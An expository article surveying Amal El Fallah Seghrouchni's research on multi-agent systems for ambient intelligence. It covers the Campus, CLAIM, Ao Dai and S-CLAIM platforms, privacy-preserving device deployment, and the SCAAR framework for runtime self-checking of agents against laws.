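# Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni's research on ambient intelligence and constrained autonomous agents, and her later arguments on AI ethics

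## Ambient intelligence built from software agents

Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni is a Moroccan computer scientist who spent most of three decades researching software agents and the systems they form. She received her doctorate from Pierre and Marie Curie University in Paris in 1991 and the French qualification to supervise research in 2000. She headed the multi-agent systems group at LIP6, the university's computer science laboratory, and was also an external collaborator of Thales Airborne Systems from 2009 to 2015, according to Womentech's biographical page, *Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni*. She later held public office in Morocco. Nearly all the systems her group produced are joint work, and several began as doctoral theses. LIP6 lists those of Alexandru Suna (2005), Andrei Olaru (2011) and Ahmed-Chawki Chaouche (2015).

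### Basic terms

An agent is a program that perceives its surroundings, pursues goals and chooses its own actions. For example, a heating controller might read the temperature in a flat, aim to have the bathroom warm by seven and work out when to start the boiler. An agent is autonomous if it can make decisions without help from another entity. El Fallah Seghrouchni, Breitman and colleagues (2008), in *Ambient Intelligence Applications*, concluded from this that an autonomous agent can refuse a request even when it is able to carry it out. The heating controller could refuse a request for more heat in the bedroom because the bathroom comes first.

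A multi-agent system is a set of interacting agents whose joint behaviour may differ from what the designer intended for each. If one agent lowers the blinds to keep a room cool and another switches on the lamps whenever the room goes dark, the lights will be on at noon even though both agents work as planned. A programmer writes a BDI agent in terms of beliefs, desires (goals) and intentions (plans the agent has committed to). For example, a student's BDI agent on a campus might have the belief that the library shuts at eight, the desires to collect a book and to get dinner, and the intention to go to the library first.

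Ambient intelligence means everyday surroundings fitted with connected devices that sense what people are doing and assist them unobtrusively. For example, a lecture room might dim its lamps when the speaker opens the first slide. Which help is relevant depends on context, meaning the user's place, time, activity, devices and company. Olaru (2011), in *A Context-Aware Multi-Agent System for AmI Environments*, describes a researcher finishing an article on the last day before a deadline. A colleague's message about an interesting link would normally be welcome, but in this case it should wait until the next day.

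A norm is a rule saying what agents must or must not do, which an agent may take into account when deciding. "No sound in the reading room" is a norm for the agent on a student's phone, which might still play an alarm if the student is about to miss an exam. (The SCAAR framework, which her group developed with Thales engineers, leaves the agent less room: a separate part of the program does the checking.)

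### Why agents and not a central controller

Many smart environments of the early 2000s had a central controller. El Fallah Seghrouchni and colleagues cited a network of household appliances under central control, and a bathroom at Philips's research laboratory where an interactive mirror coordinated the other devices, evaluated the reading on the scales and recommended a health programme. In both, the designers had fixed the services in advance for a given scenario. That works when the designers know which devices will be present, but people carry phones and laptops in and out, and two manufacturers may use different names for the same function. The group's solution was to give each device its own agent and have the agents divide the tasks among themselves. They called this choreography, as opposed to orchestration by a central controller.

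*Ao Dai* (El Fallah Seghrouchni, Olaru and colleagues, 2010) added mobility to the argument, since an agent can travel to the machine where someone needs its service. *Towards a MAS-Based Model for Ambient Intelligence* (Olaru, 2010) argued from scale, using an imagined stadium concert with hundreds of thousands of people, most of them carrying phones that run agents. A fire breaks out on stage, the mobile network fails and the wireless hotspots are overloaded. Emergency devices near the exits send directions to the closest phones, which relay them to other phones. Each agent works out which exit is nearer from the number of links the message has crossed. A design that depended on a central server would be useless in these conditions. Olaru used the scenario to think about requirements, and nobody built the system.

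The argument for choreography is much weaker for a single building. Olaru's own survey of earlier systems includes iDorm, a dormitory installation whose main component was one central agent that learned the occupant's habits, set light and temperature accordingly, and needed attention only when the occupant overrode it. This is roughly what ambient intelligence is supposed to do. El Fallah Seghrouchni and colleagues did not test their design against a central controller, so their case for choreography rests on reasoning about scale and change rather than on measurements.

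El Fallah Seghrouchni designed the Campus framework, an architecture with three layers, with colleagues at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro. The bottom layer collects contextual data on a device's battery level, free memory, wireless link quality, and location. It infers the location by comparing the strength of wireless signals at the device with patterns recorded earlier at known spots, such as a building entrance or a meeting room. The middle layer holds the agents, a directory in which each agent publishes its services, and a shared formal vocabulary (an ontology) that helps agents with different terms understand each other's requests. The top layer is for services added for a particular site.

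The framework distinguishes context about the system, the physical surroundings, the time and the user. Agents may guess the user's role, preferences or activity, but the user is always asked to confirm or correct the guess, because software usually cannot sense such facts by itself.

In the worked example, a user at work calls the home telephone and asks it to record the football match between Real Madrid and Bayern München. The telephone's agent cannot record anything, but it finds in the directory that the DVD recorder can, and forwards the request. The recorder's name for this action is "Save", but it uses the ontology to match this with "Record". It still needs the channel, start time and duration, so it sends out a query. The television's agent finds the answer in its teletext pages. When the recorder receives the answer, it searches its message history for the request that prompted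 the query, processes that request again with the new information, and sends a confirmation, which the telephone passes on to the user.

That sequence follows from general rules, not from a plan written by a programmer. An agent tries the task itself, asks the others for what is missing, then tries again. El Fallah Seghrouchni and colleagues illustrated the case with a trace of the messages from a running program, so Campus is partly a working prototype. They reported no timings or user trial, and left further experimentation to future work.

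### Agents inside agents

Campus treats devices as equals that find each other through a directory. Another line of the group's work, which started from a programming language, arranged agents in a hierarchy. In *CLAIM and SyMPA*, El Fallah Seghrouchni and Suna complained that programmers mostly built mobile agents with object-oriented tools, so designers who thought in terms of agents had to program in terms of objects. Their language, CLAIM, lets the programmer declare an agent's knowledge, goals and capabilities directly. SyMPA, a platform written in Java, runs CLAIM agents across several computers.

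Formally, a CLAIM program is a set of agents running side by side,

Π = a₁ ∥ a₂ ∥ … ∥ aₙ,

and each agent is a tuple of ten components,

aᵢ = ⟨α, π, K, G, G′, M, C, P, S, E⟩.

In order, these are the agent's name, its parent's name, its knowledge, the goals it has yet to address, the goals it is working on, its message queue, its capabilities, its running processes, the names of its sub-agents and the effects it has already achieved. A capability consists of a triggering message, a condition, a process to run and the effects the process may have. To act reactively, the agent takes a message from the queue, finds the capabilities it triggers, checks their conditions and runs them. To act proactively, the agent starts from a goal and looks for a capability with the right effect. If that capability's condition is another effect the agent has yet to achieve, that effect becomes a new goal.

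The components π and S are what make the hierarchy. Every agent can sit inside a parent and contain sub-agents, and when it moves it takes its contents along, even to another computer, where it continues with its knowledge and messages intact. The idea comes from the ambient calculus of Luca Cardelli and Andrew Gordon, a mathematical notation for bounded places that contain processes and can themselves move. CLAIM has five operations for changing the tree:

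- *in*: an agent enters a neighbour that has the same parent;
- *out*: it leaves its current parent;
- *move*: it migrates directly into another agent;
- *open*: a parent dissolves the border of one of its sub-agents and takes over its knowledge, capabilities, processes and sub-agents;
- *acid*: an agent dissolves its own border, with the same result for the parent.

In the ambient calculus, only an ambient's position can prevent it from entering another. In CLAIM, El Fallah Seghrouchni and Suna added messages that let one agent ask permission to move and another grant or refuse it, and the programmer can rewrite how an agent handles these messages. They also gave the language a precise semantics, a set of rules for how each action changes the program's state. They described this as a first step towards verifying programs, though the verification itself had yet to be done. CLAIM was also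 a usable tool, and several applications were written in it.

A hierarchy of agents is useful for ambient intelligence because, as Olaru noticed, context is largely hierarchical too. A room is part of a floor, and a floor is part of a building. Activities have sub-activities, time intervals contain shorter ones, and services run on devices that have locations. If each room, device and user has an agent, making the user's agent a child of the room's agent records where the user is. Two agents with the same parent share a context. When the user leaves the room, a single change of parent updates the location of the user and everything they carry.

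A CLAIM agent has only one parent at a time, which makes it difficult to represent a person who is on a particular floor, in a course and in a group of friends at the same moment. The first prototype avoided this problem by covering only part of a person's context.

### A visitor on an unfamiliar floor

That prototype was Ao Dai, short for "agent-oriented design for ambient intelligence". Thi Thuy Nga Nguyen, Diego Salomone-Bruno and Olaru built it in CLAIM under El Fallah Seghrouchni's supervision. In its main scenario, someone has a meeting in a building they have never visited. A Floor agent manages the floor, each Office agent manages an office, and a PDA agent runs on the visitor's handheld computer.

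1. The visitor reaches the floor and the handheld joins the wireless network. Floor detects it and instructs the PDA agent to become its child. Nothing travels yet: both agents go on running on the machines where they started.
2. Floor creates a new agent, Navigator, and sends it to the PDA agent as a child. This time the program itself moves. Navigator now runs on the handheld, where it can supply a map of the floor and calculate a path between offices.
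3. An Agenda agent announces the meeting. The PDA agent requests a path from Navigator, and the handheld's display turns out to be too small for the map.
4. The PDA agent sends its parent a request for a larger screen. Floor checks whether it can meet the request itself, then queries its other children, and only if none of them fits does it pass the request up to its own parent. A Screen agent on the floor answers. It becomes a child of the PDA agent, which gives the visitor control of the display and also marks it as taken.
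5. The visitor walks into an office, and a message with the new location reaches the PDA agent. The agent checks whether that place is already its parent. As it is not, the agent moves under Office with its children. The screen in the corridor is fixed to its spot and cannot follow, so the Screen agent goes back to being a child of Floor. The next search for a display will start in the office, which has a screen of its own.

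Agents may exchange messages only with their parent and their children. This keeps traffic local, and Olaru expected searches to end quickly because people mostly want devices that are close by. The expectation is plausible, but his account contains no timings, and with so few agents a fast search would not have meant much. (A request that travels up and down the tree also discloses who needs what and who owns what, a matter that Ferdinand Piette's later deployment system took up.)

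The team demonstrated Ao Dai at a workshop in Paris in June 2010, using a simulation that ran on two machines and displayed the plan of a corridor at LIP6. The program supplied the visitor's position; a real building would have needed an additional layer to turn sensor readings into facts the agents could use. Olaru (2010), in *Agent Oriented Design for Ambient Intelligence*, counted three of the many aspects of context as covered so far: the user's location, the user's preferences and the available computing resources. The project did not yet cover time, activity or company. The tree did not directly help with preferences, which the agents added to their search requests.

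The work also exposed practical problems with the language, which Benea (2012) described in *S-CLAIM*: its syntax was complex and hard to follow, its application layer needed many resources to run, and it could not deploy applications on networks of heterogeneous devices. The last is a serious fault in a language meant to run smart environments, which depend on such devices. The group therefore wrote a simpler version, S-CLAIM, on top of JADE, an existing agent framework, and built a new platform around it with an interface for Android phones.

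Olaru and his colleagues went a step beyond the corridor simulation by testing a prototype of this platform in an actual smart room, with one machine running Apple's operating system and another running Windows. At one point, a student changed places and the agents moved the displayed opinions to the screen at the back. In *A Context-Aware Multi-Agent System as a Middleware for Ambient Intelligence*, Olaru, Florea and El Fallah-Seghrouchni (2013) held that several such proof-of-concept applications proved the validity of the approach. That is fair if "valid" means that the platform can be built and runs. Researchers would need a different kind of study to learn whether people who had not built it would find it helpful or would rather look for the room themselves.

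### Which information is relevant

Moving agents around a tree determines which devices are at hand, but an agent must also decide which of the many facts it receives are worth passing on. Olaru first approached this problem with AmIciTy:Mi, a simulation of about a thousand agents that he worked on with Cristian Gratie. Each agent could send messages only to those close to it and could store only a few facts. Each piece of information carried three measures of context: pressure (how urgently it should spread), persistence (how long it stays valid) and specialty (how closely it relates to each of three domains of interest). In the 2010 version, an agent calculated the relevance of a new fact as the average of four numbers between 0 and 1: pressure, persistence, a value for distance from the source, and the similarity between the fact's specialty and the agent's own. It then chose a goal, either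 to inform other agents of something or to free some memory.

In the experiment, Olaru first injected data from the three domains at random places, and the agents' interests settled into contiguous regions. He then inserted new data near the centre, which spread mostly to the regions with a matching interest, while the agents forgot older facts. Finally, he inserted high-pressure data related to no particular domain, and it reached most of the agents. No agent needed to store more than 12 top-level facts. When Olaru placed the agents at random instead of on a grid, the outcome was similar but the data took longer to spread, because in many places the agents were too far apart to communicate.

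Towards step 250 of the simulation, about 90% of the facts that agents held counted as useful. A fact counts as useful if it fits the agent's specialty, but the facts an agent has received form that specialty, so to some extent the specialty adapts to whatever the agent gets. The figure measures how coherent the distribution is, and no human reader judged whether the information was worth having. In 2010 Olaru listed further work on agents that move around, agents that drop out, and a version distributed over several machines.

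Three numbers also capture little of a person's situation, so Olaru next had each agent hold a context graph, in which nodes represent things and concepts and labelled edges represent the relations between them. He preferred this to an ontology because a person's context changes all the time, and ontologies and rules are hard to modify while a system is running. However, the graphs could not express restrictions that an ontology can, such as that nobody attends two lectures at once.

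An agent makes use of its graph by comparing it with context patterns, which are small graphs with gaps. One of Olaru's examples concerns Alice, a student, and a pattern for finding the time interval in which she will attend her computer science course. Say her agent's graph contains

Alice → attends → CS course → takes place → 10:00–12:00

and the pattern is

Alice → attends → CS course → takes place → ?

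The pattern matches the graph, and the gap takes the value 10:00–12:00. If the graph had no edge for the time, the pattern would match only in part, and the agent could tell from the unmatched edge what it still has to find out, perhaps by sending a question to the agent that manages the course. The thesis gives a scenario in which this sort of knowledge matters. Alice's train is delayed, so her agent passes the news to her schedule, from there it reaches the agent for the course, and the professor learns that she will be late. The university's agent might also receive the message but would discard it, since one student's attendance is not relevant at that level. Olaru developed the formal model, which consists of the graphs, the patterns and the matching algorithm, together with the new platform.

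### Choosing among plans

An agent that has recognised a situation still has to decide what to do, and there may be several ways to do it. Chaouche's thesis addressed this problem with what its title describes as a formal model that integrates planning and learning. He worked on the model with El Fallah Seghrouchni, Jean-Michel Ilié and Djamel-Eddine Saïdouni. The dblp bibliography *Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni* lists their papers, from a first agent model in 2013 to a version that learns from earlier experience in 2016. The model uses BDI agents, and one of the 2014 papers applies it to a smart campus.

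Suppose a student's agent has two intentions, to return a book to the library and to meet a classmate in the cafeteria. Either can come first, so there are at least two plans. Context can rule one out. If the library closes in twenty minutes and the student is standing next to it, the book has to come first. Where context leaves both plans open, past experience can decide. If earlier trips through the cafeteria at noon took half an hour, a plan that sends the student there at noon risks making them late for a 12:30 lecture. A plan may also become impossible after the agent has started it, so two further papers, from 2014 and 2015, deal with revising plans during execution, and the 2015 paper focuses on timing failures.

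## Protecting the privacy of devices in smart environments

In Ao Dai, a visitor's agent found a larger screen by sending a request through the building's tree of agents. Such a search does little harm when one organisation owns all the devices on the floor. In a block of flats, the screens, cameras and computers available to an application belong to different people, and a search for a suitable screen could reveal what each household has. Ferdinand Piette, El Fallah Seghrouchni, Patrick Taillibert, Costin Caval and Cédric Dinont published a series of papers on this problem between 2015 and 2018. LIP6 lists Piette's 2017 thesis on agent middleware for deploying applications in ambient environments.

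In these papers, deploying an application means choosing the devices it will run on, configuring them and installing any software they need. Connected devices on sale at the time mostly sent their data to an outside server and could not communicate directly with each other. Piette, Caval and colleagues (2016), in *A Multi-Agent System for Resource Privacy*, wrote that this "inevitably leads to a Big Brother effect", because users no longer own their data. They wanted the devices in a home to work together without the server. Some other program would then need information about which devices exist, but the team did not want any single program to hold this information for all of them. They aimed for resource privacy, which means that owners can stop other people from using their devices and from finding out that the devices exist.

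### Matching needs to hardware

*Deployment and Configuration of Applications for Ambient Systems* (Piette, Dinont et al., 2015) describes both the application and the available hardware as graphs, and extends an existing graph-matching algorithm to choose the devices. *A Multi-Agent Approach for the Deployment of Distributed Applications in Smart Environments* (Piette, Caval et al., 2017) gives the definitions.

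In their example application, one function gets images from a camera and another processes them on a computer. The camera must supply 10 frames a second. The computer must run Unix and have 2 GB of memory and a 1 GHz processor. Both need a connection to a shared network, with enough bandwidth for the frame rate multiplied by the image size. The application's graph has a node for each device and each relation between devices, and any node can have properties. The graph of the available hardware has the same form.

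Formally, a graph is G = (V, E, P), where V is the set of nodes, E the set of edges, and P a function that gives each node its list of property values. For each property there is an operation ∨ that combines two demands into one, and a partial order ⪯ that determines whether a demand is compatible with what a device offers. If G contains the application's hardware requirements and H the available hardware, a solution is a function φ from the nodes of G to the nodes of H such that:

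- for every edge (u, v) of G, (φ(u), φ(v)) is an edge of H;
- for every node y of H, ⋁ P_G(x) ⪯ P_H(y), where ⋁ combines the demands of all nodes x with φ(x) = y.

The condition on edges ensures that devices that must communicate are connected. The condition on properties is needed because φ can place several requirements on one device. For example, if two functions each need 2 GB of memory and memory demands are added together, φ cannot place both on a computer with 3 GB, even though the computer could run either one alone.

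Such a function is a graph homomorphism with an added condition on properties. There may be no solutions, or as many as |V_H|^|V_G|. With 23 application nodes and 50 hardware nodes, about the size of the team's example, the maximum is roughly 10³⁹. Finding a solution is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

The team adapted a branch-and-bound search:

1. Take a node of the application graph and assign it a compatible hardware node.
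2. Follow an edge to the next application node and look for a compatible hardware node along a matching edge.
3. If there is none, go back and try a different assignment for an earlier node.
4. Stop when every application node has an assignment.

For example, after placing the camera and the network, the search looks for a computer. It tries a laptop with 1 GB of memory, which is too little, then goes back to the network and tries a television box with 4 GB, which is enough. The team chose this kind of search because it runs step by step and can produce partial solutions, which one agent can pass to another to complete. The definitions do not rank solutions, so a preference for a screen near the user has to be added as a requirement or as a heuristic that guides the search.

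### Dividing the graph among agents

The 2015 version was centralised. It needed a graph of all the hardware, which amounts to an inventory of every home. The team's answer was to cut the graph into pieces and give each piece to a different agent. In their smart-home demonstrator they cut it at the network nodes, so two neighbouring pieces have only a network in common. The system has four kinds of agent:

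- An Infrastructure Agent manages one piece, such as the devices in a bathroom. It never shares its graph with other agents.
- An Infrastructure Super Agent represents a group of Infrastructure Agents, such as those of a whole house. From outside it looks like a single Infrastructure Agent, so a neighbour cannot tell how many there are behind it.
- An Application Agent manages one application while it runs. It has the graph of the application's requirements but no graph of the hardware.
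- A User Agent receives one person's requests, stores that person's preferences and context, and creates the Application Agents.

The agents leave the physical work to simpler tools, which the team called artifacts. Deployment artifacts install software or configure a device, and monitoring artifacts supply facts such as the user's location or the available bandwidth.

The owner of the hardware decides who may use it. An Infrastructure Agent can block unknown users. Piette and colleagues gave three example access levels for everyone else. An administrator has full access and can change other people's levels, a regular user can use the devices but not change the levels, and a guest can use only devices that an administrator considers non-critical. An Application Agent has the same level as the User Agent that created it, so users can't gain extra access to devices by going through an application.

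To agree on a deployment, the Application Agent first sends its list of requirements to an Infrastructure Agent that it has permission to contact. The Infrastructure Agent searches its own graph, taking the user's level into account. If it cannot meet every requirement, it sends requests to other agents in its group without informing the Application Agent. Its reply lists the requirements that the group can meet and contains no details of the hardware. If any remain unmet, the Application Agent tries another Infrastructure Agent. It orders the deployment only when all the requirements can be met. If a device fails at that point, the agents undo the whole deployment and the Application Agent starts again.

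### The video doorkeeper

The team illustrated the system with a video doorkeeper for people who need help at home, such as those with impaired sight. One part of the application monitors the doorbell. When someone rings, the Application Agent deploys another part, which shows the image from the entrance camera on a screen near the user.

Mr Snow, the user, is in his bathroom on a Saturday morning, waiting for a parcel, when his neighbour Mr Den rings. One Infrastructure Agent manages the living room, which has a television, and another manages the bathroom, which has a connected mirror. A Super Agent represents the house. A separate application supplies Mr Snow's location, so only the mirror meets the requirement for a nearby screen. Mr Den appears in the mirror, and Mr Snow tells him through its microphone that he will come over in an hour.

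Mr Snow is at Mr Den's house when his phone alerts him that a stranger is at his door. The phone's screen is too small to show the man clearly, so he decides to use Mr Den's television.

1. Mr Snow makes the request through his User Agent. He has guest access to Mr Den's house, which covers the television and nothing else.
2. The doorkeeper's Application Agent, also a guest, sends its requirement for a display to the agent that represents Mr Den's house.
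3. That agent finds the television in its own graph and replies that it can meet the requirement.
4. The Application Agent orders the deployment, and the deployment artifacts send the camera's image to the television.
5. When Mr Snow goes home, the television is no longer near him. Mr Den's agent notifies the Application Agent, which can then plan a new deployment.

Neither man recognises the visitor. Mr Snow switches on the camera's microphone and learns that it is the courier with his parcel.

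The system hides the devices on offer better than it hides a guest's request. Mr Snow learns that he may use the television, but not what else Mr Den owns or how many agents manage the house. Mr Den learns even less about Mr Snow's devices, because his agent receives only a requirement for a display. But that requirement reveals what Mr Snow is trying to do, and the agent also has to register that he has left. Mr Den also sees the courier's face on a screen the courier does not know about.

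Piette and colleagues called the result "privacy by design". The phrase fits the architecture, but they did not define an attacker or prove a limit on what the replies disclose. A guest could work out the size of the largest screen open to guests by repeatedly requesting a slightly larger display. The guest would learn nothing about devices closed to guests, provided that every agent followed the rules.

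### Tests in a replica flat

The team built a demonstration version in a replica of a flat attached to their laboratory and ran several home-care scenarios in it, including the doorkeeper. They modified commercial devices to communicate directly. Existing agent platforms such as JADE needed too much memory for small devices, so the team wrote their own in JavaScript, which also runs on smartphones and on the Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. However, devices using the EnOcean wireless standard needed a gateway that the team had to program by hand.

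They also measured the speed of the matching on randomly generated graphs, varying the number of nodes and the average numbers of edges and properties. Each reported time is the median for 100 pairs of an application and an infrastructure. The time rose moderately with the size of the infrastructure and quickly with the size of the application. Dividing the hardware among many agents with only a few nodes each was inefficient, because the agents spent much of the time cooperating. Privacy between neighbours requires at least one agent per household, but this result is a reason not to divide a home much further.

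The doorkeeper application has 23 nodes, and its infrastructure has more than 50, shared among three agents. The team concluded that the algorithm is usable in real smart homes because applications are small and mainly the infrastructure grows. That is reasonable for the typical case, but they tested only pairs with at least one complete solution. If no suitable screen exists, the search must try every possibility before reporting failure, which may take much longer. Median times also don't show how long the slowest runs take, which matters when someone is waiting at the door. The experiments measured computing time, but did not test how much an outsider could infer about a home or whether residents understood the access levels they were setting.

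### Devices and personal data

The team adopted the legal scholar Alan Westin's definition of privacy as the claim of individuals, groups or institutions to decide for themselves when, how and to what extent others receive information about them. The system does protect Mr Den's privacy by this definition, because he decides what Mr Snow can find out about his devices. This protection is useful because even a list of devices can be revealing. For example, neighbours who learn that there is a fall detector beside a bed can infer that someone in the house is frail.

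The courier gets no such protection. He owns none of the hardware and has no agent to represent him in the system. Mr Den's permission covers only the use of the television, not whose picture may appear on it. The system also doesn't limit what happens to the picture afterwards. The deployed application is responsible for its own data, and the team left the choice of safeguards to its developer. An application could therefore keep the recording for years or send it to a company's server, which is the arrangement the team had complained about.

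An Infrastructure Agent checks a user's level and excludes the devices that the level does not cover, without reasoning about privacy. If Mr Snow fell ill at Mr Den's house and the only device that could reach a doctor was a tablet closed to guests, the agent would still exclude the tablet, because it cannot weigh Mr Den's privacy against Mr Snow's health. The ethical decisions were left to the designers, who chose to keep the graphs separate, and to the owners, who choose the levels. Other researchers had built agents that decide what to disclose by applying norms, or by considering trust and intimacy. Piette and colleagues discussed that work and wrote that they, by contrast, "merely" used the properties of multi-agent systems to protect hardware resources and the structure of the system.

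In the later paper *A multi-agent platform for the deployment of ambient systems*, El Fallah-Seghrouchni, Piette and colleagues (2018) still discuss the two aims together. They start from the need to maintain "user information privacy", while their proposed solution takes account of "resource privacy".

In 2016 the team named data privacy as the next step. Piette and colleagues proposed that users should decide which kinds of data may leave their own infrastructure, and that the matching should use only hardware that complies. If Mr Snow's policy kept the camera's images inside his house, the search would rule out Mr Den's television. The courier, however, would have no say in Mr Snow's policy.

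## Agents that check their own behaviour against laws

In Piette's deployment system, a household's devices stayed private only as long as every agent followed its rules. A programming error in one agent or an untested sequence of messages could break that protection. El Fallah Seghrouchni had worked on this kind of failure ten years earlier with Caroline Chopinaud, her doctoral student, and Patrick Taillibert, both of Thales Airborne Systems. Between 2005 and 2007 they developed SCAAR (Self-Controlled Autonomous Agent geneRator), a framework that takes an agent's program and adds a part that monitors it while it runs.

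The researchers had critical applications in mind, such as embedded and real-time systems. Chopinaud (2007) wrote in *Contrôle de l'Emergence de Comportements dans les Systèmes d'Agents Cognitifs Autonomes* that an industrial customer might not trust a multi-agent system in such applications because the agents are autonomous and because unplanned behaviour can emerge when they interact.

Testing before release covers only the situations that the testers try. Model checking is more thorough, because a program explores every state that a model of the system can reach, but the number of states grows very quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents with ten states each have ten billion joint states. The team considered it unrealistic to model a whole multi-agent system, so they proposed checking the agents during execution, in addition to the usual methods.

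### From a sentence to a Petri net

The customer knows which requirements matter but usually doesn't know how the agents work, so they state the laws in ordinary language. An expert rewrites them in a small formal language. The developer programs the agents and decides how each should react to a breach, and a generator then produces the final agents.

Chopinaud, El Fallah Seghrouchni and Taillibert, in *Dynamic Self-control of Autonomous Agents*, illustrated the method with an invented problem-solving system. An agent of type A takes problems from the user, an agent of type B manages them, and agents of type C solve them. The customer sets three laws:

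- L1: an A agent must not message a B agent more than once a second.
- L2: a B agent must not create a C agent while another C agent is available.
- L3: a C agent must receive the waiting time, an identification and the data of the problem in that order, with no other message in between.

The formal language has two main operators, FORBIDDEN and OBLIGED. They come from deontic logic, the logic of what someone must, may or must not do. Each law lists the agents concerned, then what is forbidden or obligatory, then any conditions. In slightly simplified notation, L1 applies to every agent a of type A and every agent b of type B:

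FORBIDDEN (a sends a message to b)  
AFTER (a sends a message to b)  
BEFORE (1 second)

The generator translates this into a logical formula:

[send(a, b, m₁)] F(send(a, b, m₂)) [time(1)]

F means "it is forbidden that". The left brackets show when the prohibition starts, and the right brackets show when it ends. After agent a sends agent b the message m₁, it must not send b another message m₂ until one second has passed.

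This version limits each pair of agents separately. If ten A agents each sent one message a second to the same B agent, B would receive ten a second although no A agent had broken L1. This is an example of the unplanned joint behaviour that worried Chopinaud. The law was meant to let B keep up with its requests, so a customer with several A agents would need a different law.

Next, the generator turns the formula into a Petri net, a diagram that represents the state of a process by the position of tokens. The net has places, which can contain tokens, and transitions, which move them. In a net for a coffee machine, inserting a coin would put a token in the place "paid". The transition "pour" can fire only if there is a token in "paid", and it removes the token when it fires. To represent prohibitions, SCAAR also uses inhibitor arcs, which prevent a transition from firing when there is a token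 in the place.

The net also needs information about what the agent is doing, so the designer of the agent model supplies hooks that link the concepts in the laws to pieces of code. The example agents are written in Prolog, where the concept of sending a message corresponds to a clause called sendMessage, with the message as its first argument and the receiver as its second. The generator finds this clause and inserts a checkpoint next to it. Programmers could insert the checkpoints by hand, but the team considered that slow and error-prone because the checks are scattered over many parts of several agents.

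The automatic method depends on a complete set of hooks. If a programmer adds a second way of sending messages and forgets to supply a hook for it, the agent can break L1 undetected.

### Two messages 0.4 seconds apart

A finished agent has a behaviour part, which contains the original program and the developer's regulation strategies, and a control part, which contains the Petri nets. To check L1, a net needs a place that contains a token for one second after each message. Suppose an A agent tries to send two messages to the same B agent, 0.4 seconds apart.

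1. At 0 seconds, the program reaches sendMessage, and the checkpoint reports the message and its receiver to the control part. The place is empty, so the message is lawful. A token enters the place, and the clock starts.
2. At 0.4 seconds, the program reaches sendMessage again with the same receiver. The checkpoint sends a second report.
3. The token is still there, so the inhibitor arc prevents the transition for the second message from firing. The program and the net no longer agree, which the control part treats as a breach of L1.
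4. The control part informs the behaviour part, which starts the regulation strategy that the developer supplied for this law.

Chopinaud and her colleagues did not work out a strategy for L1. An obvious one would be to hold the second message for another 0.6 seconds and then send it. *Contrôle dynamique d'agents autonomes*, a short summary in French by Chopinaud, described regulation as behaviour the agent follows to get out of the situation that led to the breach. How well this works depends entirely on the developer, so SCAAR can detect a breach reliably and still leave the agent with a poor response.

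Other researchers had put the check outside the agents. Chopinaud and colleagues compared SCAAR with a system in which a mediator receives every message, applies the laws and forwards it. A mediator doesn't require changes to the agents, but it can check only messages, while SCAAR can also check an agent's internal actions, such as creating another agent. Chopinaud and colleagues also discussed an external monitor that reacted to a breach by changing the requirements to fit the new behaviour. This would defeat the purpose in a critical system, which fails if its requirements aren't met.

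### Before or after the act

Whether B receives the second message depends on where the checkpoint is. The generator can insert a checkpoint before or after an action, and the system's developer chooses which. *Contextualizing Normative Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2008), which El Fallah Seghrouchni co-wrote with Felicíssimo, Chopinaud and Briot, explains that a checkpoint before the action lets the control part block it, while one after the action can only report the breach. When Chopinaud and colleagues wrote that agents "can act as they want" and that the check comes afterwards, they meant after the agent chooses an action, so SCAAR can do more than detect breaches.

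In the example, a checkpoint before sendMessage blocks the second message, and the agent may try again at 1 second. With a checkpoint after sendMessage, B already has the message at 0.4 seconds. Since that message was sent, L1 then forbids another until 1.4 seconds.

Blocking works well for prohibitions. It also works for obligations about how to do something, such as quoting a price in the right currency, because the control part can stop a quote in the wrong one. But blocking cannot make an agent take an action it has failed to take. L3 requires such an action and, as written, has no deadline. If the third message never arrived, no event would reach the net, and the control part would report nothing.

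Laws about several agents are harder to check. For L2, B's control part must know whether a C agent is available. The team wanted to avoid a central controller, so they divided the net between the agents' control parts, which pass tokens to each other. When a control part sends a token, its agent pauses until the receiving control part acknowledges it. This keeps the two halves of the net consistent, but one agent can hold up another. The paper does not explain what happens if the acknowledgement never comes, for example because the other agent has crashed. In a real-time system, that pause could be a more serious failure than a breach of the law.

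The evidence that SCAAR works consists of worked examples. By 2007 Chopinaud had a generator written in Prolog, so the framework was more than a design. But the main paper contains no measurements of how much the checks slow an agent down, how many errors they catch that testing had missed, or how well agents recover after a breach. The slowdown matters especially for L1, because that law concerns fractions of a second and the checking itself takes time.

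### Norms that change with context

The generator gives an agent its laws before it starts running, but an agent that moves between sites may come under different rules at each. Carolina Felicíssimo, a doctoral student in Rio de Janeiro and Paris, developed DynaCROM to deal with this. It determines which norms apply to an agent at a given moment and updates them while the system runs.

DynaCROM sorts norms by four kinds of context: the environment (such as a country or state), the organisation, the agent's role and its interaction with another agent. Norms pass down from wider contexts to narrower ones. Felicíssimo and colleagues gave the example of IMD, an imaginary supplier of computer parts in Virginia. Its sales agent must take payment in dollars because Virginia is in the United States, add 6% tax because of a state norm, and ask for a 10% down payment because of its role as an IMD supplier.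 If the state changes its tax, someone edits one entry in a shared description of the domain, and DynaCROM passes the new norm to every agent it concerns.

SCAAR can then enforce these norms. Felicíssimo's thesis chapter *Contextual Norm Enforcement* describes a Japanese supplier that receives a request for 100 computers from a manufacturer in Missouri. The supplier's agent prepares an offer of 8 million yen. The norm requires dollars, so the control part blocks the message before it leaves. The agent then offers 80,000 dollars but leaves out Missouri's 6.25% tax, and the control part blocks that message too.

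In 2008 the team was still working to fully connect the two systems, because DynaCROM was written in Java and SCAAR in Prolog. They expected SCAAR to do better than MOSES, an existing system that filters messages between agents, because SCAAR could directly enforce norms in any context. They gave no measurements to support this.

Using SCAAR in an open system, where agents arrive from outside, raises a more basic problem. SCAAR has to insert code into each agent, but Felicíssimo and her colleagues, who wanted to prevent malicious actions, noted that the internal structure of such agents is normally inaccessible. They answered that visiting agents will voluntarily accept DynaCROM to learn the current norms, and will accept SCAAR's checkpoints along with it. This is plausible for an agent that is built to comply but might make mistakes. The developer of a malicious agent has an obvious reason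 to make it refuse, so an external filter like MOSES is safer against such an agent, even though MOSES checks only messages.

The thesis chapter also contains an argument against blocking every breach. A man is driving to his summer house when his pregnant wife goes into labour. He decides to go through a red light and pay the fine, because getting to the hospital matters more. If pedestrians were crossing, he would stop. Punishing breaches afterwards lets him make this decision, whereas a check that blocks them beforehand prevents it unless someone has already written an exception for emergencies.

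### Obeying a law and judging an act

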